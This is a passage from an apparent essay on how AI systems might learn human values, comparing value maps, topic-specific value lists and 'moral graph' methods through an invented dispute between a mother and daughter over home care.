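*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) separates these two ingredients formally. The meaning of a value in some domain, which the paper calls its grounding, comes from an ordering of the options by how well they fit the value. A person's value system then combines the options' scores on the different values into an overall score. The simplest way to combine two values is a weighted sum:

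score = w₁ × self-direction + w₂ × security.

In this invented example, mother and daughter both give each value a weight of 0.5, and they agree about what self-direction means.

| Option | Self-direction | Security, mother's meaning | Security, daughter's meaning | Mother's score | Daughter's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home as now | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Stay, with an alarm and a daily visitor | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
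| Move to a care home | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The mother prefers to stay as she is and the daughter prefers the care home, even though a map of their priorities would put them at the same point. An assistant could not settle the argument by asking how much each of them cares about security.

The assistant could also misread what people do. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) showed formally that a system that infers what people want from their behaviour can get their values systematically wrong if it ignores the concepts they use to understand a situation. For example, if the mother refuses to give a carer a key, the assistant may conclude that she cares little about security, when she sees a stranger with a key as the danger. Rane and colleagues propose inferring a person's concepts and values together.

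*Interpretation as Linear Transformation* (2025) goes further and gives each person a separate value space with its own dimensions. A concept such as "home" is then an arrow in that space. Its length represents how much the concept matters to the person, and its direction represents how they understand it. If this were right, mother and daughter might have no common map to be placed on. But the separate spaces are an assumption of the model, and similar circles keep appearing in different countries, which is evidence that people share at least some coordinates. People can share this pattern of priorities and still mean different things by the same word.

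Readers agree closely when they rate posts for personal security, but this may not show that security is clearer than most values. Epstein and colleagues had people rate social media posts from 0 to 6 for each of the 19 values. For personal security, one reader's rating differed from the average of the other readers by only 0.41 points, the smallest gap for any value, compared with 1.62 for caring. Readers probably agreed mainly that most posts had nothing to do with personal security. And two people can agree that a post is about safety but disagree about what would make an old woman safe.

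*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* notes that guidelines for AI too often describe values in non-specific language, so developers have to work out what the values mean in context. A definition of "value" would not spare them this work, because it doesn't explain what security in particular means. The map is slightly more useful, because the assistant can use it to identify which words to ask about. Before recommending anything, the assistant could ask the mother and the daughter separately what would make them feel that she was safe.

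### Averages that describe nobody

If half of a population scores +1 on self-direction and −1 on security, and the other half scores the reverse, the average is zero on both. An assistant built to match that average would treat the two values as equally important. It might suggest that the mother spend half of each week in a care home, which nobody in the family wants.

This is a problem with averaging more than with maps. Researchers can keep each person's position, or sort people into types, as Zhang and colleagues did with their five types. This keeps the disagreement visible, but a developer then has to choose which positions the assistant should respond to.

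Even one person's profile is an average over situations. Liscio and colleagues point out that someone may generally value freedom over safety but reverse the order during a pandemic. The mother may insist on deciding for herself about everything except her medicines. Klingefjord and colleagues add that people's values change for the better as they learn, so averaging loses some of what the most experienced people know. They describe the result as "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". Daughters who have been through a parent's move to a care home may know something that the average respondent doesn't.

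### A new list for each situation

Liscio and colleagues respond by replacing the single list with a separate list for each topic. In their method, Axies, a small group of people reads opinions about one topic and writes down the values behind them. Software picks each new opinion to be as different as possible from those the group has already seen, so that a few readers can cover a large collection. The readers then compare their lists, merge values that mean the same thing and give each remaining value a defining goal.

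Six researchers, in two groups of three, tried this on about 59,000 Dutch opinions on lifting Covid-19 restrictions and about 3,200 on local energy policy. One person who wanted nursing homes to readmit visitors wrote that "Loneliness and isolation are a bigger killer than Corona". One of the Covid lists includes mental health, with loneliness as a keyword. Mental health would matter to the mother, and no single Schwartz value names it.

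Two raters then judged how useful it would be for a policymaker to know what citizens thought about each value. For each topic, they rated the values written for it much higher than Schwartz's. The 72 crowd workers who labelled opinions also found more of the topic-specific values in them, and agreed more often about which were present. Their agreement on Schwartz's values was poor on average.

The comparison somewhat favoured the new lists because the crowd workers labelled opinions from the same collections that the lists came from, although a list made for one topic is partly meant to fit that topic better. The usefulness ratings are weaker evidence, since they came from only two graduate students with a background in technology and policy. Crowd workers found Schwartz's values about as clear as the Covid values and clearer than the energy values.

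This method still relies on a definition. Liscio and colleagues asked the readers to check their lists against Schwartz's main features of values, but left out the requirement that a value hold across situations. Without that requirement, the energy lists could include "landscape preservation", and also "distrust" and "inevitability", which are hard to recognise as goals. The two groups' lists for the same topic also differed. Liscio and colleagues call them consistent because every value in one list overlapped with at least one in the other, but a single opinion labelled with both values counted as an overlap.

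Making one list takes only about nine hours of reading and discussion in total, shared among three people. But a chatbot would need a great many lists. As *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* points out, nobody can enumerate all the possible uses of a general-purpose model, and each use might need its own list. Somebody also has to decide what counts as one situation and whose opinions to collect. A list for home care based on what adult children write would probably differ from one based on what their parents or paid carers write. Scores on "landscape preservation" also can't be compared with scores on "mental health", so separate lists lack the common coordinates that made a map attractive.

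### Asking people what they pay attention to

Klingefjord and colleagues start from a definition instead. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they treat values as criteria that people use to make choices and that are not merely a means to an end. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the second criterion reflects a value. Their full definition of a value is a set of such criteria that a person often uses together in a certain kind of choice.

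GPT-4 collected values by interviewing people about what they attend to when they choose, then turned the answers into "values cards", each with a title and a short list of what the person attends to. The cards separate values that a survey would group under one word. "Honesty" becomes at least three values, depending on whether a person attends to the strength of the evidence, how the listener might misunderstand, or whether the words feel true to who they are.

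The cards can also resolve a conflict that appears on the map. One question in their trial came from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A participant who began with freedom might end up with a card about encouraging her to make her own choice, and one who began with authority and tradition might end up with a card about helping her find people with more life experience. Freedom and tradition are far apart on the Schwartz circle, but one reply could follow both cards. Similarly, the mother's card might mention chances to decide for herself, and the daughter's might mention signs that someone would notice a fall. An alarm that the mother chose and controlled could satisfy both.

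Cards alone don't determine which value a model should use. Klingefjord and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write stories in which a person moves from one value to another, and asked participants whether that person had become wiser. If most participants said yes, the researchers added a link from the first value to the second for that type of situation. The result is a "moral graph". They ranked its values with PageRank, an algorithm devised for ranking web pages, in which a link from a highly ranked value counts for more.

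In a trial of this method, 500 Americans answered three questions, about abortion, a child who refuses to do homework, and the weapons used by the rioters of 6 January 2021. Participants typically took 15 minutes, or roughly 125 hours in total. Their answers produced a graph of 85 values and 100 links. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and a similar share thought the graph was fair even if their own value didn't come out as the wisest.

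These figures are encouraging for the process, but they measure satisfaction. The links are less certain, because the prompts instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants may have been agreeing with a persuasive story, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is open to bias from the model. Showing other participants an equally persuasive story about the opposite change would be a good check.

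It is also unclear how specific the cards are. Participants endorsed 38.2% of the cards they saw from their own question and 38.3% of those from the other two. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values carry over to new situations. But if a card written about riot weapons suits a question about abortion equally well, it may be so agreeable that it suits almost any question. Participants saw only the cards closest in theme to their own value, which complicates both readings.

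The same answers can also produce a different winner under a different ranking rule, so somebody has to justify the choice of rule. One value, from a woman with relevant experience of the abortion question, rose to the top under PageRank as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues interpret this as expertise being recognized. The values people endorse may still not be right, even though participants considered at least one reason before they answered. *Full-Stack Alignment*, which shares the study's three authors, extends this kind of detailed description of values from AI systems to institutions.

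Klingefjord and colleagues could not reconcile two values in about 4% of cases, and they left those conflicts out of the graph. The family's problem could easily be one of these. If the mother refuses an alarm and nobody can visit every day, someone has to choose between her independence and her safety. In many countries the law leaves that choice to her as long as she understands the risks. An assistant could follow the same rule without knowing where she, her daughter or the average citizen falls on any map.
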